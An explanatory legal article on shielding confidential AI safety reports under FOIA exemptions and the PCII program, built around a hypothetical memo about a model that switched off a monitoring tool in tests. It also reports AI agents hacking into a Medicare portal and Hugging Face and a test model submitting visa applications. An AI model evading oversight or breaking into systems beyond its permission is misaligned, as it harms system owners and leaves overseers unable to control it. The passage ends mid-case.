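# Legal protection for confidential safety information given to governments and industry bodies

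## What a company risks when it reports a safety problem in confidence

In confidential safety reporting, a company tells a government body, an industry group or another company about a fault, an accident or an attack, on the understanding that the recipient will not publish it. Airlines, hospitals, power companies and software firms have done this for decades. Reports of near misses can help other firms avoid the same problem and let governments learn of dangers before a disaster happens. But an official's promise of confidentiality does not bind a court, and it usually does not override a law that gives the public access to government records.

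Legislatures have therefore passed laws to protect particular kinds of report. In the United States, these include technical data on cyberattacks, information about critical infrastructure such as power grids, safety reports from pilots and airlines, and hospitals' analyses of medical errors. AI developers now have similar problems to report, such as models that evade oversight in tests or break into other people's computers, but the older laws cover some of these reports better than others.

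### The example memo

Suppose that a safety engineer at an AI developer has written a memo with four parts:

- (A) a finding that an unreleased model switched off a monitoring tool in tests;
- (B) the test method;
- (C) the training details that explain the cause;
- (D) the account names and network addresses of outsiders who tried to copy the model.

She wants to send it to a federal agency, a state agency and a rival developer whose models may have the same fault. The memo is invented, but a real report might well contain something like each part. Part A is an admission, and it is the part a regulator or plaintiff would most want. Part B would help other developers look for the fault, but it would also help anyone who wanted to train a model to pass the test without fixing the fault. Part C is commercially valuable. Part D is about other people, who may have privacy rights, and it is the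 part most like the data that cybersecurity teams already exchange.

### Six risks

1. Release under a public-records law. Such a law lets anyone request documents that a government body holds, and "anyone" includes competitors. For example, a reporter asks the federal agency for every AI incident report it received this year, and the agency sends her the memo.

2. Use by a regulator. The agency that receives a report may itself have the power to penalise the sender. For example, an official at the state agency compares part A with the developer's advertising and opens a case for deception.

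3. Lawsuits and discovery. Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit at which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A memo that admits a fault also fixes a date by which the company knew of it, and proof of knowledge can raise the damages. For example, a hospital sues after the released model switches off a monitor on its network, and its lawyers demand the memo.

4. Loss of trade-secret status or attorney-client privilege. US law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it protects a lawyer's advice only while the client keeps that advice confidential. Most federal appeals courts have refused to let a company show privileged papers to the government and then withhold the same papers from private plaintiffs. For example, the rival copies the training method in part C and argues in court that nobody who posts a secret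 to a competitor has kept it.

5. Antitrust claims when a rival receives the information. Competition law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an exchange of sensitive information can serve as evidence of one. For example, both developers postpone a release after reading the memo, and a customer sues them for agreeing to hold back.

6. Onward sharing with other agencies. For example, the federal agency forwards part A to a consumer-protection agency and part D to the police, neither of which has promised the developer anything.

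The risks depend on who receives the report. The two agencies are subject to different public-records laws, one federal and one state, so one agency could have to release a page that the other could withhold. Neither law applies to the rival, because both cover only government bodies. The rival also has few obligations to the developer unless the two have signed a confidentiality agreement.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

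Several of these risks became visible in Australia in 2026. In an internal test, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had set an AI agent (a model that carries out a task on its own, here with internet access) to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent failed to get non-public data from one health body and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models, and that it hacked into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. The government believed that no personal information had leaked. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

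The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the files did. OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The company didn't discover the breach until 11 August, 54 days after it happened, so it took only 30 days of that time to tell the government. It sent the message to a public mailbox meant for tip-offs about security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that administers the portal, first saw it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days. When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September, he said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

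OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explanation gives no reason to think that fear of liability delayed the email.

After the email arrived, though, information about it spread to other parts of government, the press and parliament. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September. A government task force considered whether anyone had committed a crime, and Albanese said that a referral to the police was possible. ABC News obtained the email, which describes how the agent made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. On 23 November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of related emails and text messages in parliament after a senator asked for them.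 An exemption from a public-records law would not have prevented this, because such an exemption limits what an agency must release to people who request records, not what a minister can table.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion. The government therefore seems to have begun investigating OpenAI because of what OpenAI had told it. A company lawyer could conclude that reporting a problem invites an investigation. But the case is only loosely parallel to the example memo, because OpenAI was writing to the owner of the system its agent had entered, and the owner had an obvious claim to know.

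### The Federal Trade Commission's probe

The American case concerns a regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, a senior FTC official told Reuters about an industry-wide investigation into AI developers. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the Reuters report as published by BNN Bloomberg, states that the agency intends to demand information and testimony from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, a research group that tests AI models.

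The FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. Outside organisations were to receive theirs later. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the two subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation of federal law (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

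The official told Reuters that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had concerns about the companies before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and that the hack made the matter more urgent. The demands also cover documents in the companies' own files, which a company holds whether or not it has reported anything. It would therefore be wrong to read the probe as a punishment for candour. METR's presence on the list matters more to the memo's author, because a developer that gives its test results to an outside evaluator creates a second copy that can be subpoenaed.

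Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that in October told the whole AI industry to report incidents immediately and remedy them. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the order on 9 October. The day before, Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The force described reporting as a national security obligation and specified no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). Ferguson therefore helps to lead both the body that demands the reports and the agency, the FTC, that is investigating companies required to submit them. A rule could keep the reports out of the FTC's case files, but Aydogan mentions none.

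By then, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI in their own state courts under consumer-protection laws, and Iowa and Nebraska had cited the conduct of its rogue agents, including the Hugging Face hack, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Arkansas asked its court to halt tests of advanced models until OpenAI had adequate safeguards. California's attorney general sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so the Iowa and Nebraska complaints are not evidence that anything leaked from a confidential file. But both states argue that an incident contradicts what the company told its customers about safety, and part A of the memo would support that argument just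 as well.

### Kinds of protection

Each of the six risks has its own legal remedy, and a statute may offer one of them without the rest.

| Risk | Protection | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Release under a public-records law | A public-records exemption lets or makes the agency withhold the document | Leaks, and disclosure to a court or a legislature |
| Use by a regulator | A use restriction bars government from using the information for certain ends, such as regulating the sender | The same facts, if the regulator finds them elsewhere |
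| Lawsuits and discovery | An evidentiary privilege keeps the document out of discovery and out of evidence; a liability shield stops or limits the suit itself | Under a privilege, other evidence of the same events; under a shield, claims outside its terms |
| Loss of trade-secret status or attorney-client privilege | A non-waiver rule provides that sharing does not give up either one | What a recipient has already learned and can use unseen |
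| Antitrust claims | An antitrust exemption permits specified cooperation between competitors | Any cooperation beyond what the exemption specifies |
| Onward sharing | A handling rule limits who may receive the information, and for what purpose | Recipients whom the rule allows |

Small differences in wording determine how strong these protections are. An exemption that only permits an agency to withhold a document leaves the decision to officials, who may change their minds or be replaced. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, an exemption that seems to fit part C better than part A.

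Liability shields take effect at different stages of a case. An immunity can end a case at the start. An affirmative defence is weaker because the company must prove that it met the law's conditions, and it may have to go through discovery to do so. The company could therefore have to hand over the memo even if it wins.

Most of these protections also have conditions. A statute may cover only voluntary reports, only reports to a named office, or only certain kinds of content. Part D might qualify under a cybersecurity law that does not cover part C of the same document.

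### The act of sharing and the harm in the report

A liability shield can cover the act of sharing information or the harm that the information describes. If it covers sharing, nobody can sue the developer for sending the memo. For instance, the outsiders named in part D could not claim that the developer breached their privacy by passing on their account names. If it covers the harm, the hospital whose monitor the model switched off also loses its claim.

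The argument for protecting only the act of sharing is that injured people lose very little. The hospital could have sued over the monitor if the developer had kept silent, and it still can. Protecting the developer from liability for the harm itself would remove that claim, and with it some of the developer's reason to fix the model before release. Ferguson suggests in the Reuters report that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. His suggestion is about liability for harm, so he could also favour strong protection for the reports.

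However, a developer that hesitates over the memo is probably worried that the hospital will sue and use the memo to prove what the developer knew and when. It is probably not much worried about a suit from the people in part D. Protection for the act of sharing does not address its worry about the hospital.

An evidentiary privilege is a compromise between the two because it keeps the report out of court but leaves the underlying facts available. The hospital's lawyers may not read the memo, but they may still question the engineers and demand the test logs. If such a privilege had covered OpenAI's email to Services Australia, an Australian prosecutor could still have examined the portal's own records, and the privilege would not have affected whether the intrusion was a crime.

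The compromise works less well when the report contains information found in no other record. The test logs would show that the model switched off the monitoring tool, which is most of part A. The explanation in part C is harder to find elsewhere, because an engineer may have worked it out while writing the memo. A privilege that covers her analysis could deprive the hospital of the best account of why the model failed, but without the privilege she might never have written it down.

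## The Freedom of Information Act and its exemption for trade secrets

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, requires federal agencies to release the records that someone requests unless one of nine exemptions applies. A company that has reported a safety problem will usually rely on two of them. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. Exemption 3 covers information that another federal statute requires or permits agencies to withhold.

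Neither exemption mentions safety, so the developer's lawyers would have to show that the example memo is business information or find a statute that covers it.

### From request to lawsuit

Suppose that the memo is among the AI incident reports that a reporter requests from the federal agency.

1. Request. The reporter describes the records she wants and doesn't have to give a reason. The agency has 20 working days to respond, but records routinely take many months to arrive, according to El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, a sworn statement by a lawyer at the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

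2. Search. Officials look through the agency's files and email for matching records.

3. Notice. If the agency thinks it may have to release confidential business information, Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, tells it to notify the company that supplied the information. Companies can mark sensitive passages in advance, which makes notice more likely.

4. Objection. The company has a reasonable period to explain why the agency should withhold the record.

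5. Decision. The agency releases the record, withholds it, or blacks out parts of it. In general it must release any part that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If it overrules the company's objection, it must explain why in writing and give the date on which it plans to release the record.

6. Lawsuit. The reporter can sue for release. The agency must then justify what it has withheld, usually with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each document without revealing its contents. The company can instead sue to stop a release, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit.

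The executive order protects companies less than these steps suggest. It creates no right that companies can enforce in court, although many agencies have written the same steps into their own regulations. It also still defines confidential business information as information whose release could cause "substantial competitive harm", a test the Supreme Court rejected for Exemption 4 in 2019. An official who sees no competitive harm in releasing part A, the finding that the model switched off its monitor, might therefore not consult the developer unless the developer had marked the passage.

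### Suits by companies and the Trade Secrets Act

The Supreme Court set the rules for reverse-FOIA suits in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler had federal contracts, so it had to give the government reports on its employment of women and minorities. When outsiders requested reports about a plant in Delaware, the agency holding them decided to release them, and Chrysler sued, arguing that FOIA's exemptions prohibited the release. The Court disagreed, because an exemption frees an agency from its duty to disclose a record but does not forbid the agency from disclosing it.

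But the Court left companies another argument, based on the Trade Secrets Act. The act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee also loses the job. A company can't sue under the act itself, but it can ask a judge to overturn an agency's decision to release a record by arguing that the release would violate the act.

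The Trade Secrets Act makes Exemption 4 much stronger than its wording suggests. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which hears many FOIA cases, held that the act covers at least everything Exemption 4 does. So if part C, the training details, falls under Exemption 4, officials can't choose to release it to the reporter unless another law authorises them to. Prosecutions are rare, so the act probably protects companies more through reverse-FOIA suits than through fear of prison.

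These suits are hard for companies to win because the judge normally looks only at the evidence the agency had and asks whether its decision was lawful and reasonable. The developer's objection letter may therefore be its only chance to supply evidence. When a requester sues, the judge decides the question afresh and the agency has to prove that the exemption applies.

### Three tests for "confidential"

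FOIA does not define "confidential", and courts have changed the definition twice.

In *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group wanted the financial records of companies that ran hotels and other businesses in national parks. The appeals court in Washington held that commercial information was confidential only if its release was likely to "impair the Government's ability to obtain necessary information in the future" or to cause substantial harm to the supplier's competitive position, according to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*. The court sent the case back for evidence of competitive harm. For the next 45 years, companies that wanted secrecy usually had to show how a competitor would use their information.

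*Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) is the closest of these cases to the example memo. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collected candid reports of accidents and faults from plant staff. The institute gave the reports to the commission, the industry's regulator, on condition that the commission would not publish them without the institute's consent. An advocacy group requested the reports.

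The full appeals court ruled against the group and created a separate test for information that a company submits voluntarily. Such information was confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The judges reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if the government published it. They kept the *National Parks* test for information that companies are required to submit, because the government can still demand that information even if it publishes what it receives.

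The Supreme Court replaced both tests in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. The trial judge ordered the department to release the figures, finding that this could cause the stores some competitive harm but not substantial harm. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the department declined to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, appealed instead.

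The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that "confidential" meant "private" or "secret" when Congress passed FOIA, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. This definition applies whether or not a company volunteered the information, and the company no longer has to prove competitive harm to meet it.

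### Assurances of privacy and foreseeable harm

The words "at least" left open whether a company needs the government's assurance at all. The Justice Department says it usually doesn't. The American Society of Access Professionals' *Exemption 4* (2024) includes training slides that summarise the department's position. The company must customarily keep the information private, and the government must either have promised confidentiality, openly or by implication, or have given no sign that it would publish the information.

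Trial judges in Washington have taken a similar view. In *Renewable Fuels Association v. EPA* (2021), the judge held that private information generally stays confidential unless the agency has said or clearly implied that it will not keep it private. In *WP Company v. Small Business Administration* (2020), news organisations won access to the names of borrowers under pandemic loan programmes and the amounts they had borrowed, because the application forms had warned that the government would release such information. An AI developer should therefore read the agency's reporting form before submitting the memo. If the form says the agency publishes the reports it receives, marking the memo confidential may not protect it.

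The other condition, from the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, is that an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. Courts have used this standard to bring back part of the harm test that *Argus Leader* removed. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that an agency can meet the standard under Exemption 4 by showing that release would foreseeably cause commercial or financial harm to the company that supplied the information. The agency or the company must explain the expected harm, but it need not be as large as *National Parks* required.

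Government lawyers can counter that the 2016 standard does not apply to Exemption 4 material because the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits its release. The statutory text strongly supports this argument, but accepting it would leave the standard with almost no effect on business records. A developer would be unwise to rely on the argument when it can describe the harm in its objection letter.

### Why Exemption 3 is more predictable

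Under Exemption 3, a judge asks whether another statute allows or requires agencies to withhold this kind of information, and whether the record falls within that statute. Nobody has to show that the information is commercial, that the company kept it private, or that its release would cause harm, and the 2016 standard does not apply. Since 2009, a new statute has had to cite Exemption 3 to qualify, which makes the relevant laws easier to find. Qualifying statutes include the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) and the law behind the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program.

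A statute that requires officials to withhold information gives companies the most certainty, because officials have no choice and companies can read the statute before they submit anything. Under Exemption 4, the outcome depends on how the company has treated the information, what the agency told the company, and what harm the company can describe years later.

Exemption 3 may also protect more of each document. In a 2026 case on export-control records, summarised by the website FOIA Advisor, a judge held that an agency need not separate out the harmless parts of a record that it properly withholds under this exemption. The point did not decide the case, because the judge also found that the agency had adequately separated out those parts.

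Judges sometimes disagree about which statutes qualify. The Justice Department keeps a list of those that courts have accepted, with asterisks marking provisions that one court has accepted and another has rejected. A qualifying statute also protects only the information it covers.

### What the exemptions leave open

Neither exemption creates a privilege in a lawsuit. A hospital that sues over the model can still demand the memo from the developer and subpoena the agency's copy. The judge may order the hospital's lawyers to keep the memo confidential, but the developer has to request that order.

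The exemptions also do not restrict what officials do with the memo inside government. FOIA states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, so a committee could obtain the memo and publish it. Some Exemption 3 statutes set their own limits on use and onward sharing.

### The example memo under both exemptions

Part C, the training details, is the easiest to protect. The appeals court in Washington defines a trade secret as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make or process goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The training details fit this definition well. Before the court adopted it in 1983, many courts used a broader one, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, and part C would probably meet that one too. Trade secrets do not have to pass the separate test for confidential commercial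 information.

Part B, the test method, may be a trade secret if the developer uses it to prepare models for sale. Otherwise it can qualify as confidential commercial information if the developer keeps it private. The Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* starts with whether the company customarily keeps the information "private or closely-held". Sending the memo to a rival doesn't necessarily end that status, since information that two companies keep secret can still be closely held. But the developer would have a much better case if the rival had signed a confidentiality agreement first.

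Part A raises the harder question of whether a finding about dangerous model behaviour is "commercial" at all. Two older decisions from the appeals court in Washington suggest that it is. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), the makers of artificial lenses for the eye had told the regulator about patients' bad reactions. The court held that these reports were commercial because the makers needed the safety data to get approval to sell the lenses. In an earlier round of *Critical Mass*, in 1987, the court held that reports of safety problems at nuclear plants were commercial because publishing them could affect the utilities' fortunes.

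More recent decisions have interpreted "commercial" more narrowly. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the government argued that the names of companies that supplied a drug for federal executions were commercial because publicity would hurt the companies' business. The same appeals court held that the commercial consequences of disclosure do not, on their own, make information commercial. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Department of Labor* (2025), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that federal contractors' figures on the race and sex of their employees were not commercial.

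The developer should therefore argue that it uses the test result to decide whether it can sell the model, much as the lens makers used their safety reports, and not that part A would embarrass it or frighten its customers. Because of that use, part A probably counts as commercial while the developer is preparing the model for release. The same finding would be harder to classify as commercial if it concerned a research model that nobody intends to sell.

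Even then, a reporter could argue that developers don't customarily keep such findings private. El-Mallawany points out that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within weeks. The developer would have to show that it treats its own unpublished findings differently. Because part A is a short statement that is easy to separate from the technical parts, the agency might also release it and black out everything else, so that the public would read the admission without the explanation.

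Part D, the account names and network addresses of the people who tried to copy the model, is not obviously commercial. If they had bought access to the model, the developer could call the names part of its customer list, though the 2023 decision on drug suppliers makes that uncertain. FOIA's exemptions for personal privacy may cover individuals' names. Exemption 3 is more promising, because CISA 2015 protects some technical data about attacks. It's harder to find an Exemption 3 statute for Parts A to C, so they depend mainly on Exemption 4.

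### Requests for AI evaluation records

People have already used FOIA to request records from the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2024, the journalist Todd Feathers requested papers from every meeting of the institute's consortium of outside organisations (*AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*). MuckRock, a website that publishes such requests, lists this one as completed. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, requested messages between institute staff and consortium members that contained terms such as "misinformation".

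A lawsuit by Protect Democracy has led the government to state which exemptions it thinks apply to AI records. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable AI models before their release. The White House told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not reveal its contents or which companies had agreed to it. Four days later, Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of participating companies. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and industry share information about software vulnerabilities (Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026)).

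The group sent its requests to four agencies. By 1 September, according to El-Mallawany, the Office of the National Cyber Director had replied that it would need more than 20 days. The Office of Science and Technology Policy had refused to accept a request that arrived as an attachment. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged theirs. Protect Democracy sued that day. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce the key documents.

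The government refused the request in a letter and index dated 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 and 5 (internal deliberations and legal advice) |
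| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The claims about the 28 messages matter most for companies. The government argues that Exemption 4 applies because it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. If a court accepts this, the exemption can protect a company's information even after officials have put it in their own correspondence. For Exemption 3, the government relies on CISA 2015, which deals with sharing information about cyber threats. It's less clear how that statute could cover a framework the government wrote.

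The claim under Exemption 1 is also open to challenge, since that exemption covers only classified information. According to El-Mallawany, the White House reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. The government can sometimes classify a document after someone requests it, so that acknowledgement may be compatible with the Exemption 1 claim. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims. The claims show what government lawyers are willing to argue, but a developer can't yet rely on them.

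Exemption 4 may not protect CAISI's own test results, because it covers only information "obtained from a person" outside the government. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), the appeals court in New York held that the central bank's records of its own loans did not meet this condition, because the bank had generated the information itself. CAISI evaluates developers' models before they become public, under agreements that its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has announced. If CAISI's staff discovered that the model switches off its monitor, a reporter could argue that the government generated this finding and that the exemption therefore does not cover it. The developer could still protect the training details it had supplied.

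### The dispute over broad exemptions

Transparency advocates think Exemption 4 already covers too much. In a partial dissent in *Argus Leader*, Justice Stephen Breyer objected that a business and an agency could now keep information from the public simply because both wanted to. He feared they would do so for "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". He would have applied the exemption only where disclosure would cause genuine harm to the business.

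The objection has more force in AI because the government has stopped publishing much of what it learns. In June, officials told CAISI to stop releasing its assessments of models, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the centre was still not publishing its research in November. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) complains that researchers and journalists cannot learn how the government decides which models need review, or whether it applies the threshold consistently. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of using regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment.

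The usual reply is that companies will not volunteer information if the government publishes it. This was the reasoning in *Critical Mass*, and *Exemption 4 of the FOIA*, a Justice Department slide deck, lists encouraging companies to submit confidential information among the exemption's purposes. Another argument, which Hickok accepts, is that keeping the government's benchmark secret stops adversaries from working out which attacks it can detect. The same reasoning applies to the test method in part B.

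The reply is convincing for a voluntary memo like the engineer's, but weaker for reports the law compels, because the government will receive those whether or not it keeps them secret. *Critical Mass* treated the two differently for this reason, and *Argus Leader* removed the distinction from the definition of "confidential". The reply also does little to justify withholding the framework or its legal basis, since the public could read them without any company having to reveal a fault.

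For part A, an agency could compromise by releasing the finding with the developer's name blacked out. Other developers would learn that a model had switched off its monitor, and the public would learn that the government knew about it. But so few companies build the most capable models that readers might guess which one sent the report.

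## The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 qualifies under Exemption 3 of FOIA. Unlike FOIA, it also limits how officials and litigants may use the reports it covers.

Congress passed the act as part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the attacks of September 2001. Private companies own much of America's power, banking and telephone networks, and the government wanted the companies to describe the networks' weak points. The president had proposed only a FOIA exemption for information about vulnerabilities. A House committee broadened the exemption to cover critical infrastructure information and added some protections that industry representatives had sought, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

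The act now forms sections 671 to 674 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024). Most of the practical detail is in DHS's rules, part 29 of title 6 of the Code of Federal Regulations. DHS issued interim rules in 2004 and final ones in 2006, and it described its amendments in the Federal Register (2022) as editorial. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs the program. The agency shares its initials with CISA 2015, the act on cyber threats. A report becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) once the program accepts it.

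### What the act covers

To qualify, information must not be customarily public, and it must relate to the security of critical infrastructure or of a "protected system" that such infrastructure depends on. eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, the current text of the rules, lists three kinds:

- actual, potential or threatened attacks on the infrastructure, or interference with it;
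- the infrastructure's ability to resist them, including security tests and risk assessments;
- operational problems and their solutions, to the extent that they relate to such attacks or interference.

An ordinary equipment failure may therefore fall outside the act.

### From submission to loss of status

Suppose that an electricity company finds a flaw in the software that controls its circuit breakers and wants to tell the government.

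The company may submit a report because it owns the information. State and local governments, trade associations and individuals may also submit reports, but federal agencies may not, according to CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection*. The report must go to the program's office or to a federal employee whom the program's manager has designated to receive it. If the company sends it only to another official, the act does not protect it.

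The company must put an express statement on the report. The act's model statement describes the information as "voluntarily submitted to the Federal Government in expectation of protection from disclosure" and names the act. Someone at the company must also sign a certification that the information is not customarily public. A company that reports by telephone has 15 days to follow up in writing.

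Protection begins when the office receives the report, before anyone has decided whether it qualifies. The office has 30 days to acknowledge it and assign a tracking number. If the paperwork is defective, the company gets another 30 days to correct it.

The program's manager then decides whether to accept the report for protection, or "validate" it. The rules require this decision only "as soon as practicable". If the office is initially inclined to refuse, the company can add an explanation or withdraw the report. It can also ask the office to return or destroy the report if protection is finally refused, so it risks little by applying. The manager can approve types of information in advance, and reports of those types count as validated when they arrive.

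The office marks each validated report with a notice that cites Exemption 3 and warns of penalties. Companies can't apply this marking themselves. Officials must keep the report in a secure place, and anyone who copies it must copy the marking too. Readers must be trained, have homeland security duties and need to know the specific information, according to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*. State and local employees must also sign a non-disclosure agreement.

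A state agency normally makes an arrangement with the program before receiving any reports. The agency promises to raise every available legal defence if someone requests a report under the state's public-records law. It may use the report only to protect infrastructure or to investigate and prosecute crimes. It needs the company's written consent to pass the report to anyone the program has not already authorised.

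After validation, a report can lose its protected status only if the company asks in writing for the protection to end or the office finds that the information was already customarily public when submitted. A later leak is not a ground for removing the status.

### What each protection provides

| Protection | What it provides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Federal public-records exemption | FOIA does not apply to the report or to the submitter's identity | Congress and its auditors can still obtain the report |
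| State public-records exemption | A state or local government that receives the report from the program may not release it under its own records law | The exemption does not cover a government's own original |
| Limit on use in civil suits | Nobody may use the report directly in a civil case without the submitter's written consent | The submitter must have acted in good faith; criminal cases fall outside the limit |
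| Limit on regulatory use | Agencies may use the report for purposes such as analysis, warnings and recovery, but not for "collateral regulatory purposes" unless the submitter and the program's manager consent in writing | Officials may use it to investigate or prosecute crimes |
| Non-waiver rule | Submission does not give up trade-secret protection or any legal privilege | The rule creates no new privilege |
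| Penalties for leaks | A federal employee who knowingly discloses the report without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and loses the job | State officials and contractors fall outside this penalty |

The act also exempts submissions from the rules on ex parte communications, which restrict private contact with officials who are deciding a case.

The limit on civil suits may be the most valuable of these protections to a company, but its scope is uncertain. The rules define direct use to include use as evidence or in discovery, and extend the ban to drafts and copies the submitter keeps. On that reading, people who sue the electricity company could not use the company's own copy of the report. But CISA tells submitters that the protections apply only to the government's copy.

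The agency's guidance and the rules may be compatible, because the guidance could refer only to how a company handles its own copy, while the rules govern what litigants may do with it. The rules also carry more legal weight than a web page. However, the act does not mention retained copies, and a judge could decide that the rules go further than Congress did. DHS's *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, a page archived in 2016, states that no court had overturned the act's protections, although some state courts had discussed them as a secondary issue. A company therefore cannot count on keeping its own copy out of a lawsuit.

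The act does not protect a company from liability for the harm that a report describes. It also creates no private right to sue, so the company could not claim damages under the act from an official who leaked the report.

### Information from other sources

The act leaves governments and private parties free to obtain the same information in other ways and to use it as other laws allow. If a state inspector finds the faulty circuit breakers, she can act on what she has seen. An FTC subpoena for a company's own files would probably count as another way. In 2012 Congress added that federal employees who learn something independently may disclose it under the whistleblower law.

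Submitting information to the program also does not satisfy a company's duty under another law to report it to a federal agency. For example, a factory that must report its emissions under the Clean Air Act still has to do so.

A submission counts as "voluntary" unless DHS used its own legal powers to compel it, so the factory could give the program a copy of data that another agency requires. The program's copy would be protected, but the other agency's copy would stay subject to the usual rules.

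The act excludes information that companies submit to obtain a licence or during regulatory proceedings. DHS's rules apply this exclusion only to DHS's own proceedings, a narrower reading than the act's wording suggests. In lawsuits under the securities laws, the act also excludes certain official filings and documents that accompany an offer of securities.

### The Santa Clara map case

A California county tested the difference between the government's copy of submitted information and the submitter's own copy. In June 2006, the California First Amendment Coalition, an open-government group, requested Santa Clara County's digital base map under the state's public-records law. The map combined property boundaries, streets, buildings, aerial photographs and tax assessors' data. The county sold copies of the map, and the coalition estimated that the property data alone would cost about $250,000.

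The county refused, and the coalition sued in October. The following January, the county told the court that it was submitting the map to California's homeland security office as critical infrastructure information. DHS validated the map as PCII, and the county argued that federal law now prohibited its release.

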